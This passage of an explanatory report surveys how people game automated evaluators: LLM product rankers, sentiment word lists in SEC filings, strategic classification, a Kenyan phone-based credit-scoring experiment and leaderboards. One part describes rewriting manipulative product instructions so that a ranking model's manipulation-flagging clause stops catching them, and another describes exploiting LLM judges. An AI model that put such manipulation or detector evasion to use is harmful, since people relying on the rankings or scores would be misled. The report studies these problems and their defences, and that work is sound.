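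The fifteen instructions started out very different but ended up alike. Under the final versions, the rewriter had to keep to the facts, use words a buyer would probably use, and lay out the product's features so they were easy to scan. The instructions also worked on GPT-5 and Claude, which were not used in the revisions.

Practice helped less than a better writing tool. With GPT-4.1 doing the rewriting, even the best revised instructions raised products by only about 0.3 places on average. GPT-5 and Claude raised them by about 0.56 with one sentence of instruction and no practice. A newcomer with a newer chatbot could therefore outdo an experienced seller with an older one, although a seller with both experience and a newer chatbot might do better still. The applicant's tool similarly affected cover letter scores.

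Bagga and colleagues also tested a simple defence, a clause instructing the ranking model to list misleading or manipulative descriptions and rank them lower. They tried it against 14 kinds of manipulation, including fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands. The more often a model flagged a kind of manipulation, the lower the products using it tended to rank. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attempts, while the other three models flagged fewer.

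The researchers then had a model revise some manipulative instructions to rank well without being detected. The flag rate for one set, which originally relied on extreme superlatives, fell from 100% to below 8%. With GPT-5 as the ranking model, the original version moved products down by 4.14 places, while the revised version moved them up by 0.52. The lower flag rate could mean that the text became honest or that the manipulation became harder to spot. The revised instructions asked for a neutral tone and no exaggeration, which supports the first explanation. A seller who practised against this clause would apparently learn to write plainer descriptions.

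### When competing sites do the same

All these experiments changed one page at a time. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when competitors use the same method. It used about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents on six subjects, from video games to news, and measured how much earlier answers cited a page after it was rewritten.

Most methods did little even for a single user. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject showed a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method, which put a short summary at the start of a page, moved retail products up by 0.36 places. Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference from Aggarwal's results to the measures used, since an answer can use more of a page without citing it earlier.

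Placing a retail product first among the documents given to the model moved it up by 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much. The first document is usually the page that ranks highest in an ordinary search, so sites with good search rankings may keep much of their advantage in AI answers. But the comparison makes SEO look more effective than it is, because the researchers put the page first themselves, whereas a real site would have to earn that position.

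The gains from rewriting shrank as more sites adopted the same method, and approached zero when all of them did. They had to, because a ranking has only so many places. If a share *a* of the pages adopt a method and move up by *g* places on average, the others must move down by an average of

*a* × *g* / (1 − *a*).

When half the pages adopt a method, the other half lose as many places on average as the adopters gain. When 80% adopt it and gain an average of 0.1 places, the remaining 20% lose an average of 0.4. The last sites to adopt a method can therefore lose a good deal even when it helps adopters only a little.

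An average of zero can also conceal large gains and losses. Aggarwal and colleagues optimised all five pages at once and reported the change in visibility by each page's position in Google's results:

| Method used on all five pages | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing sources | −30.3% | +2.5% | +20.4% | +15.5% | +115.1% |
| Adding quotations | −22.9% | −7.0% | +3.5% | +25.1% | +99.7% |
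| Adding statistics | −20.6% | −3.9% | +8.1% | +10.0% | +97.9% |

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that generative engine optimization (GEO) could help small creators compete with large companies. This is the most hopeful result for small sites, but they measured search position, not the size of the site, and a large company's page can rank below a hobbyist's. The percentages are also relative to each page's earlier share of the answer, so a page that had hardly appeared could double its visibility with a few extra words.

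The table also assumes that every site optimises. If small sites are slower to do so, they may lose. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how an unchanged page fares when competitors rewrite theirs. The study varied the share of the five pages that competitors had rewritten, from none to 80%. The unchanged page had 20.0% of the answer when nobody optimised, and an average of 18.0% across all levels of adoption.

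Sourirajan and colleagues at the bank Capital One also trained a small model to read the competing pages before choosing how to rewrite a site's page. Pages rewritten this way averaged 29.9% visibility across the same levels of adoption, compared with 25.2% for the next best method. Their visibility fell by 11.4% as adoption rose from none to 80%, the smallest decline of any method. Sites that relied on a single kind of rewriting, such as adding quotations, did much worse, and at 80% adoption they had less visibility than an untouched page has when nobody optimises.

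Creating this advantage took a lot of computation. For each of 39,990 training examples, the researchers tested up to 50 combinations of rewriting methods and generated five answers from the engine for each combination, or up to almost ten million answers in total. Site owners can look up competing pages, but they would have trouble testing 50 versions of a page on a real engine, which has to find each new version before it can cite it.

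A language model also rated the rewritten pages less faithful to the originals (4.90, down from 8.29) and the answers worse at attributing claims correctly (4.18, down from 6.15). The researchers point out that these ratings drop when any material is added, even if it is true. They had told the rewriter not to invent facts, but the ratings don't measure how often it complied. If the winning pages did contain more invented material, honest sites would be at a disadvantage however often they optimised.

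### Twenty rounds with the same ranker

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated how repeated revision affects a whole collection of web pages. It used 120 questions on six subjects, each with five to ten pages, and a ranking model that never changed. In every round, the simulation found the five measurable features, such as length or the number of headings, that best distinguished the top 10% of pages, then rewrote some of the other pages to resemble them. A model from another company judged the pages' quality.

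After 20 rounds, the correlation between resembling the winners and quality had fallen on all six subjects, by 0.068 on average. It fell from 0.164 to 0.060 for news and from 0.110 to 0.063 for retail products. These correlations were weak to begin with, so the ranking features had never been a good guide to quality.

Rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. When the researchers had pages rewritten towards randomly chosen features, the correlation fell by 0.036 for news, about a third as much as before, and hardly changed for retail products. Average page quality didn't generally fall either, staying about the same on several subjects and rising for retail products. A likely explanation is that good and bad pages can be rewritten to have the same visible features, which then no longer distinguish them. Updating the ranker could help if the new version relied on something harder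 to copy. Shifting the weights among the same features would just give site owners a new target, and adding some randomness to the ranking would only slow them down.

The simulation can't show who gains from repetition, because it has no lasting repeat players. In every round, each page outside the top group had, on average, a two in seven chance of being rewritten, regardless of earlier rounds. Over 20 rounds, a page that never reached the top would get about six rewrites. A version in which some sites rewrote their pages every round and others never did would better resemble competition between a large publisher and a hobbyist.

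### Visibility and traffic

This section's evidence from the real web is about rankings. Affiliate sites ranked well in Google's results for product reviews, and JCPenney ranked well for a season. Both had money, and either had experience or could buy it. The experiments on AI answers measured each source's word count and position in the answer, not how many people visited the site. The researchers generated those answers themselves, except in a test by Aggarwal and colleagues on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised visibility by about a fifth.

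A larger share of an answer may bring a site few visitors if people read the answer without clicking through. Claims about traffic also need a comparison group. An agency can truthfully report that its clients get more visitors from AI engines than they did a year ago, but sites that did nothing might also get more, because more people now use those engines. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* therefore asks for controls or random assignment in any study of clicks, and warns against crediting GEO with the growth of the engines. An agency could test this by rewriting a random half of its clients' pages and comparing visits to the two halves over the same months. With enough clients of different sizes, it could also see whether small sites gained as much as large ones.

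## Company filings written for machine readers

Since 2011, companies on American stock exchanges have been able to look up one of the rules investors' software uses to score their reports, whereas website owners have to work out what a search engine rewards. Each company files an annual report and three quarterly reports every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them on the public website EDGAR. Investment funds download these filings in bulk, and some of their software measures the tone of the text. Tone can move the share price. According to CFA Institute's *When Managers Change Their Tone*, the short-run return on the shares was 0.55% lower when executives' prepared remarks to investors became more negative by one standard deviation.

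The simplest way to score tone is to count negative words:

tone score = 100 × negative words / all words.

Researchers used to count the negative words in annual reports using a general psychological dictionary developed at Harvard. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, found that almost three quarters of the words counted this way are not usually negative in finance. They published their own list, which became a standard tool for researchers and the financial industry. A published word list is about as fixed as an evaluator can be, and any company can calculate its score before it files.

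In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues treated the publication of the list as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that affects some participants more than others. Their study covers what real participants did, unlike most experiments on cover letters and web pages.

### Machine readers and two word lists

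The study compares companies whose filings attract many machine readers with companies whose filings attract few:

1. EDGAR's logs show which internet address downloaded each filing. The researchers counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day, and added known web crawlers.
2. For each new filing, they estimated machine readership from downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters.
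3. They counted the words in each filing that were on the Loughran–McDonald list, and those on the Harvard list.
4. They tested whether the link between machine readership and negative words changed after 2011, leaving out filings from 2011 itself.

The last step fits an equation of this form:

negative words = *β*₁ × (machine readership × after 2011) + *β*₂ × machine readership + other factors.

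The other factors include the year, the company or its industry, and measures such as size and profitability. The coefficient *β*₁ shows how much more companies with many machine readers changed their wording than companies with few did.

The Harvard list serves as a comparison. If companies had less bad news after the financial crisis, words on both lists should have become rarer, but if they were writing for software that used the new list, only the words on that list should have become rarer.

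Machine downloads of company filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten investment institutions with the most machine downloads were quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. A download shows that a machine fetched the file, but not whether software scored its tone or which word list the software used.

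### Nine to eleven fewer words in 10,000

The table converts the main estimates into words per 10,000 words of text. The changes are for a company with machine readership one standard deviation higher, or nearly six times as many machine downloads.

| Word list | Average filing | Change after 2011, with industry controls | Change after 2011, with company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran–McDonald negative words | 163 | −11 | −9 |
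| Harvard negative words | 404 | +2 (could be zero) | +5 |

A reduction of 9 to 11 words is about 5–7% of the average. The typical difference between two companies in the same year is probably smaller, because the standard deviation also reflects the growth in downloads over time.

Cao and colleagues suggest that Harvard words increased because managers used them in place of words on the new list. But they counted words without tracing individual replacements, and some of the increase may come from Harvard words that aren't bad news. Loughran pointed out in Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*, for example, that nobody is alarmed to find "liability" in a company report.

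The timing supports the researchers' explanation. Filings in the top third by number of machine readers and those in the bottom third followed similar trends until 2011, then diverged. Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, so some companies could have reacted earlier, but other researchers had cited it only ten times before 2011. Companies with many machine readers also cut back on four other kinds of words that the paper had listed, including words about lawsuits and uncertainty.

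The words whose use fell most are less convincing evidence. They included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "restructuring", some of which fell by 10% to 35%. This comparison covers all companies, and the earlier period includes the financial crisis, when companies had more to restate and restructure. The main result still held when the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

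### Format, BERT and tone of voice

Companies with more machine readers also made their filings easier for software to process. An increase of one standard deviation in machine readership was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in a readability index, which measures features such as whether software can find the tables and extract the numbers. Downloads by people were not linked to the index. Software would have struggled to tell where a table began in a 2005 filing by the restaurant company Applebee's, while a 2012 filing by Bank of Hawaii marked every row and cell. Changes like these help anyone who analyses the numbers by machine.

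Other investors may lose from these filings, at least in relative terms. Shares traded sooner after filings that were expected to have more machine readers, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.14 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in expected machine readership. Dealers would be expected to widen the gap if they feared trading with someone better informed. Funds with fast software read filings repeatedly, so they may have gained at the expense of people who read one occasionally.

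Word lists became less important as language models improved. In 2018 Google released BERT, a model that considers word order and context, so replacing a listed word with a synonym may not help. Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial text to count negative sentences in the section of the annual report where management discusses results. EDGAR's download data ended in 2017, so they measured a company's exposure to machine readers by the share of the company owned by investors that had advertised AI jobs, and by the supply of IT graduates where its investors were based. On both measures, more exposed companies reduced their negative sentences more after 2018, and the differences were statistically significant.

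This result is weaker than the one for the word list because the data on investors end in 2019, so they cover only one year after BERT's release. The financial version of BERT dates from 2020, so companies were presumably not testing drafts on that exact model. They could have used BERT itself, which Google had made freely available, or they could have written more positively for some other reason.

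The researchers also analysed recordings of 43,462 calls with investors from 2010 to 2016, using software to rate how positive and how excited the voices sounded. When machine readership was one standard deviation higher, voices were rated 0.28 standard deviations more positive, even after allowing for whether earnings had beaten forecasts. The link with excitement was much weaker. This analysis had no before-and-after comparison, and executives may also want to sound cheerful for human listeners. But at least one chief executive, Luke Ellis of the hedge fund company Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

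### Outside finance and the risk of lawsuits

If positive wording helps the share price, companies need some reason not to remove every negative word. In Cao and colleagues' model, the reason is that doing so risks their reputation and invites lawsuits. Let *a* be how much a company brightens its tone, *b* the rise in the expected share price per unit of tone, and *k* how much the company values a higher price. If the cost is *c* × *a*², the company does best at

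*a* = *k* × *b* / (2*c*).

A company that needs to raise money has a larger *k*, so it should brighten its tone more. A company that is likely to be sued has a larger *c*, and doubling *c* halves how much it should brighten its tone. Making a filing easier for machines to read increases *b*, so companies have a reason to improve the format and brighten the tone together.

The data are broadly consistent with this. The table shows how far the use of Loughran–McDonald words fell relative to Harvard words after 2011, again for machine readership one standard deviation higher.

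| Companies | Relative fall, words per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Greatest increase in outside finance (top quarter) | 18 |
| All others | 13 |
| Industries with the highest risk of lawsuits (top quarter) | 10 |
| All others | 16 |

Neither difference is conclusive. The one-sided p-values are 0.071 for finance and 0.027 for lawsuits, and two-sided tests would roughly double them to 0.14 and 0.054. Companies raising money differed more clearly in format. The readability of their filings rose by 0.32 standard deviations for each standard deviation of machine readership, compared with 0.23 for the others.

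The researchers measured lawsuit risk by industry, so something else about those industries could explain the smaller fall. Companies there may have had more bad news to report, or lawyers who insisted on explicit warnings. If fear of lawsuits is the reason, it restrains gaming differently from the earlier defences. A template detector works only if it recognises the template, but shareholders can sue over a misleading report that the scoring software failed to flag. Few job applicants or website owners face a comparable risk when they choose flattering words.

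### Repeat players without a one-shot group

Every company in the study files four times a year, so the study has no one-time filers to compare them with. It compares companies by their incentives and number of machine readers, but does not test whether a company's fortieth filing is better adapted than its first. Experience may have mattered little, because the list was public and a first-time filer could read it as easily as a company that had filed for decades. Comparing new and established companies with similar numbers of machine readers would show whether experience still helped.

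The study also doesn't measure who gained. It shows that companies changed their wording, but not that the companies that changed most got a higher share price than their results justified. A company may also use fewer negative words because its business is doing better, so the study can't separate gaming from improvement in an individual filing.

### Whether investors were misled

Investors seem to have adjusted at least partly. Cao and colleagues found that the Loughran–McDonald score predicted returns less well after 2011. Companies learning to manage the score could explain the decline, but many predictors of returns weaken once researchers publish them, because investors start trading on them.

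In a follow-up study, *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024) estimated how negative each listed word was in different years by inferring its meaning from the words around it. The negative words became less negative in annual reports but not in investor calls or financial news. Managers have time to polish an annual report but have to answer questions on a call immediately, and journalists have less reason to protect the company. The words may have become less negative in annual reports because companies still use them in routine passages but avoid them when they have bad news.

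The meaning of the listed words changed significantly after the list came out in 2011, but it had also changed after an earlier law on companies' internal controls took effect, so the list was not the only influence. Only the words that were still strongly negative predicted later events. A one-standard-deviation increase in those words was associated with a 0.16% lower return and 20.3% higher odds of accounting fraud. An investor who gave every listed word equal weight would have missed some of this information.

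Investors can also replace the list. *The colour of finance words* (García, Hu and Rohrer, 2022) used share-price reactions to 85,530 investor calls to train an algorithm to identify which words were good or bad news. It rated "issue" as very negative, for example, though the 2011 list doesn't include it. The new words, together with basic facts about each company, explained 4.6% of the variation in price reactions, while the old list's other words explained 2.1% and the basic facts alone 1.7%. The old list may always have been the cruder tool, so this doesn't prove that gaming had spoiled it. The researchers published their words too, so someone could test whether companies have begun to avoid "issue".

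Other research suggests that managers can mislead investors for a while. *Earnings Management and Tone Management* cites evidence from 2014 that managers used tone to conceal poor future performance. *Stiff Business Headwinds and Unchartered Economic Waters* found that share prices fell when executives used more euphemisms on a call and then continued to drift down, so investors apparently saw through the euphemisms only in part. Neither finding is specific to machine readers. A direct test would check whether share prices first rose and later fell back at the companies that cut the most listed words for a machine audience.

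### Language models as readers

Investors now also put filings into chatbots, which have no published list of bad words. The best evidence so far concerns companies disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* finds that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies followed by analysts with technical backgrounds issued voluntary forecasts about themselves less often, relative to other companies. The relative drop was 19.8% of the average rate.

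The paper's explanation is that a chatbot may invent a forecast when a company hasn't issued one, so investors are less likely to notice the company's silence. Investors who know this also trust genuine forecasts less, so companies gain less by issuing them. In 10,000 queries about real companies, ChatGPT often supplied forecasts that didn't exist or missed ones that did, and analysts reacted less to genuine forecasts after ChatGPT's release. But the data end in 2023, and companies with technically trained analysts may have had other reasons to withhold forecasts, such as uncertainty about how AI would affect their business.

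Companies also use language models to write. *More Than Human*, a study of investor calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than other language but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead tended to use less of it. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* estimates that up to 4.5% of new text in company disclosures in 2024 was AI-generated, and cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI at work.

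Intermediaries have started advising companies on preparing reports for chatbots. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026), written for investor-relations officers, cites an academic study in which annual reports published as web pages influenced language models more than PDFs did. DFIN (2026), which sells financial-reporting software, recommends accurate data tags and consistency between the text and the tables. Following this advice on format and accuracy should help human readers too. Tone is harder for outsiders to check, because a company can run a draft through several public chatbots and soften whatever they criticise before anyone else sees it.

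## Theory and a field experiment on evaluators that expect gaming

Loughran and McDonald made their word list to measure tone and didn't plan for companies that would write to suit it. An evaluator's owner can instead assume that participants will adapt, and look for a rule that still works after they have. Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. In the standard version, the evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person reads the rule and decides whether to change the features it measures, such as a test score or a number of credit cards. Changing a feature takes effort or money, so people do it only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance that is worth more to them than the effort or money.

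Most of this research is mathematical, but one team has tried out the idea on more than 1,500 people in Kenya.

### One pass mark for two groups

Suppose the foundation in the grant example now scores projects out of 100 and wants to fund every project with a true merit of at least 60. A grant is worth 1 unit to any applicant. Applicants can raise their scores without improving their projects, which costs the consulting firm's clients 0.05 units per point and everyone else 0.10. Clients will therefore add up to 20 points if they need them, and other applicants will add up to 10.

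If every applicant were a client, the foundation could set the pass mark at 80. Only projects with a merit of 60 or more would reach it, so gaming would cause no mistakes. With two groups, no pass mark sorts every project correctly. In the table, the burden is the average cost of the points a good project needs to pass, assuming that the merit of good projects is spread evenly from 60 to 100.

| Pass mark | Clients funded from a merit of | Others funded from a merit of | Burden on good clients | Burden on good others |
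|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At 75, the foundation funds clients whose projects are too weak and rejects other applicants whose projects are good enough. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018) proved in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that this pattern is general. When one group has higher costs than another and the evaluator must apply the same rule to both, its best rule wrongly accepts some members of the lower-cost group and wrongly rejects some members of the other. This happens even if the evaluator knows each group's costs exactly. Hu and colleagues were thinking of social groups, such as students who can and can't afford test preparation or several attempts at an exam. Repeat players with low costs would fit the model equally well.

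The last two columns show what *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the *social burden*. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, an evaluator can become more accurate than a rule that ignores gaming only by increasing this burden. The most accurate rule imposes a greater burden than any less strict rule. The paper also finds that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, and that the gap widens as the evaluator gets more accurate. In the example, the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.25 as the pass mark rises from 70 to 80. A theatre that applies on its own with a merit of 65 would need 15 more points to reach 80, which would cost 1.5 units, more than the grant is worth. The theatre therefore goes without the grant because other applicants game the score.

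Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against the burden and often choosing a rule between the two extremes. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a training method with a setting that controls this trade-off.

### A subsidy that helps only the evaluator

The foundation might try to help applicants who don't use the firm by lowering their costs. Suppose it minds rejecting a good project more than funding a weak one, so it starts with a pass mark of 70. It then pays half of these applicants' costs, bringing them down to 0.05 per point. Both groups can now raise their scores by 20 points, so the foundation raises the pass mark to 80 and no longer makes mistakes.

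No applicant is better off. An applicant outside the firm with a merit of 65 used to buy 5 points for 0.50 and now must buy 15 for 0.75. One with a merit of 70 used to pass without buying any points and now pays 0.50. Good clients also pay more, and clients with a merit between 50 and 60 lose their grants. Only the foundation can gain, if making fewer mistakes is worth the cost of the subsidy.

Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist, including for the group that receives the subsidy. In other cases, a subsidy makes the evaluator's mistakes less unequal. The harm in the example comes from raising the pass mark afterwards. If the foundation had kept it at 70, the subsidy would have saved other applicants money, although some weak projects would have got through. The two-ticket scheme for résumés avoids this problem only under the assumption that the best pass mark stays the same.

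These models assume that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. They can represent a one-shot player's ignorance only by making gaming harder for that player. They also treat every change as gaming, so they leave out applicants who raise their scores by improving their projects. Above all, the evaluator has to know how hard gaming is, and somebody has to measure that.

### Paying people to game an app

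Many lenders in Kenya decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. At the time of the experiment, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated these lenders' software and paid people to game it. A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), revised some of the estimates.

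The later version quotes a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Posing as 30 people made him a repeat player, whereas an ordinary borrower has one SIM card and a few loans to learn from.

The 1,557 participants were smartphone owners whom the team recruited in Nairobi. The app recorded when they made calls, sent texts and used other apps, and gave them a new challenge every week:

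1. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on how people used their phones, so the app recorded their natural behaviour.
2. In simple challenges, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The team chose the behaviour and the amount at random.
3. From these data, the team estimated how costly each behaviour was to change. It then calculated two scoring rules for each personal characteristic, a standard one and one that allowed for gaming. Each rule used at most three behaviours.
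4. In the final challenges, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income. Some participants saw the exact rule and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. Others learned only what the app was trying to guess.

The team modelled the cost of changing a behaviour as

cost = ½ × *c* × (change)²,

where *c* measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The first few extra texts are easy and later ones get harder. If a rule pays *β* cents per action, a person does best by adding *β*/*c* actions. The last column of the table applies this formula to a payment of 1 cent, for someone without advanced technical skills.

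| Behaviour in a week | Estimated *c* | Extra actions for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of calls, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and simple counts were easier than averages. Some people also found indirect methods. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them.

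People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier. When differences that the survey didn't explain are included, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as one at the 10th. The two groups in the grant example also differ by a factor of two.

### How the robust rule works

A standard rule uses the weights that best predict income from people's natural behaviour, *x*. The robust rule uses the weights that best predict it from

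*x* + *β*/*c*,

which is how people will behave once the rule pays them *β* per action. Changing a weight therefore changes the data that the rule has to work with, and the calculation takes this into account.

If everyone sent 29 more texts, the rule could subtract 29. Gaming does damage because some people send 50 more and others 10, and it's impossible to tell from the count which of them would have sent many texts anyway. For the same reason, the position of the budget table distorts the foundation's ranking only when some applicants know about it and others don't. The robust rule therefore tends to reduce the weight on behaviours that are easy to change, since people differ most in how far they change them. It can also increase the weight on a behaviour if the people who find gaming easy are the ones the rule is meant to select.

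The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made, deducted 0.395 for each text sent and added 0.065 for each text received. The robust rule still added 0.542 cents for each call, but it cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107, ignored texts received and deducted 0.121 for each evening text. Given the estimated costs, the standard rule's deduction gave people a reason to send about 11 fewer texts a week, compared with 3 for the robust rule's general deduction for texts sent.

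### What the robust rule gained

The team measured each rule's error as the typical difference between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics. The table combines all the characteristics in the final challenges.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
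| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Rule disclosed, as the model had predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule's error when disclosed was only 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule's, so using it avoided 59% of that increase. But the robust rule was slightly less accurate when nobody had a reason to game.

Participants who didn't see the rule were poor at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw it. Secrecy worked well here, but the challenge changed from week to week, so the experiment can't show how long secrecy would keep working against people who faced the same rule for months, as the fraudster did. The disclosed version is a better guide to that situation, because its participants start out knowing what a repeat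 player might eventually work out.

People gamed the standard rule much less than the model predicted. The rule's error was about $1 higher than in the control weeks, a quarter of the predicted increase. The model correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better, but for income alone, it did better by $0.19, well within the margin of error.

The choice of characteristics probably also made the robust rule look better. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the team favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, and these tend to be more sensitive to gaming. Neither rule could have identified high earners well, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

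Measuring the costs took months of paid challenges, so the team also tried the cheaper method of asking online workers and experts how people would respond. For seven behaviours, the survey estimates of *c* ranged from 3.8 to 5.9, while the experimental estimates ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. The survey therefore missed most of the difference between texts and calls. Even so, a robust rule based on the survey would have captured about 80% of the predicted improvement for income, though none for intelligence.

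### Retraining on old tricks

Many owners wait for gaming to appear and then retrain the evaluator on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, where half of the people could game ten times as easily as the rest. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded. Retraining reduced the error to 1,491, but the next retraining raised it to 4,215 because people had stopped using the old trick and the rule began to reward it again. After 1,000 rounds, the rule was still switching back and forth. The robust rule's error was 6.86.

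The researchers chose the numbers to show how badly retraining can fail, so the size of the errors means little. A simple improvement may be to retrain on data from all earlier rounds. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version, doing so cut the error from 3,961 to 8.4 after two rounds of retraining and to 2.1 after a hundred, compared with 1.9 for the robust rule. An owner who keeps examples of old tricks is less likely to reward them again, although the first few versions may still do harm.

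### The Ladder

An evaluator can also limit what participants learn from each submission. Even a score alone can reveal a lot. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers and reports each contestant's percentage correct. A contestant who knows none of the answers submits 100 random answer sheets, then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60%, but the contestant would still get only about 50% on new questions.

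*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that prevents most of this. It reports a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the example, the scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If the previous best is 50% and the margin is 5 points, there is only about an 8% chance that at least one of the 100 sheets will change the reported score. The contestant almost always sees the same number and can't tell which sheets to reverse.

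Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when participants base each submission on earlier results. It also worked well on the submission files from a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. But honest participants also get less feedback. Someone who makes a real improvement of 1 point sees no change until several such improvements add up.

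The Ladder is weaker against someone with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test questions needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly in proportion to

*M*/ε³,

where *M* is the number of accounts. With a fixed number of questions, 8 accounts double the error that the theory allows and 27 triple it. The Kenyan fraudster's SIM cards worked much like extra accounts, as do the code names under which AI companies test variants on the Arena.

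The method also protects only against fitting to chance features of a particular test. If a participant discovers that an LLM judge accepts a class of wrong answers, the participant's score will rise by more than the margin and the Ladder will report the higher score. Preventing this exploit requires a better judge or a procedure such as commit-first judging.

### Accepting people at random

A sharp pass mark encourages gaming because one more point can turn a certain rejection into a certain acceptance. The foundation could instead reject every project that scores below 50, fund every project above 70, and raise the chance of a grant by 5 percentage points for each point in between. An extra point is then worth 0.05 units. Clients pay 0.05 units for a point and other applicants pay 0.10, so nobody gains by buying points.

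The foundation still makes mistakes, since a project with a merit of 55 has a 25% chance of a grant and one with a merit of 65 has a 25% chance of rejection. If the two groups are equally large and merit is evenly spread, the foundation makes as many mistakes as it would with any sharp pass mark between 70 and 80. But the mistakes now fall equally on both groups, and nobody spends anything on gaming.

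Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show more generally how randomness can make an evaluator more accurate and more efficient when it measures a single feature. They also study whether a random rule is stable. Stability is a problem in the grant example because once nobody buys points, the foundation could eliminate its mistakes by returning to a sharp pass mark of 60. Applicants who expect this will start buying points again, so the foundation has to commit to the lottery.

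Random acceptance also helps people who can apply repeatedly. A project with a merit of 55 has a 68% chance of winning at least one of four lotteries. To prevent this, the foundation would have to draw once per project, keep the result, and recognise the project when someone resubmitted it under another title.

### Noise and leakage in private tests

An evaluator can also choose its tests at random. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026 by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies an evaluator that tests AI models on a limited set of tasks. The developer can train for the test but has limited effort. In the paper's model, training always makes the AI better at the tasks it is trained on, so the danger is that the developer neglects everything else.

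If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on others. Truong and colleagues prove that no such set can guarantee the best model for society if the evaluator doesn't know all the tasks that matter. A secret, random task gives the developer a reason to prepare for any task that might come up, including those the evaluator doesn't know about. This works partly because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

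Repeated testing gradually reveals what the evaluator really has. Suppose that in each round it scores a model on *k* tasks drawn at random from a much larger collection, and the developer then sees those tasks. If scores on single tasks have a variance of σ², the average score has a variance of about σ²/*k*. Lost alignment is the difference in average performance, over all the tasks that matter, between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. After *t* rounds,

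lost alignment ≤ 4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + |*F*|),

where |*F*| is the number of tasks that matter and *B* is the largest difference that any two models can have on one task. More tasks per round make the score less noisy but tell the developer more.

With 1,000 tasks in total and 20 per round, the developer has seen 100 after five rounds, and the bound is 4*B* × 100/1,100, or 0.36*B*. After about 17 rounds the bound passes *B* and is no longer informative, because lost alignment can never be larger than *B*.

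| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Bound after 5 rounds | Round in which the bound passes *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45σ | 0.10*B* | 67 |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 0.36*B* | 17 |
| 80 | 0.11σ | Above *B* | 5 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many tasks, so the guarantee runs out about four times as soon.

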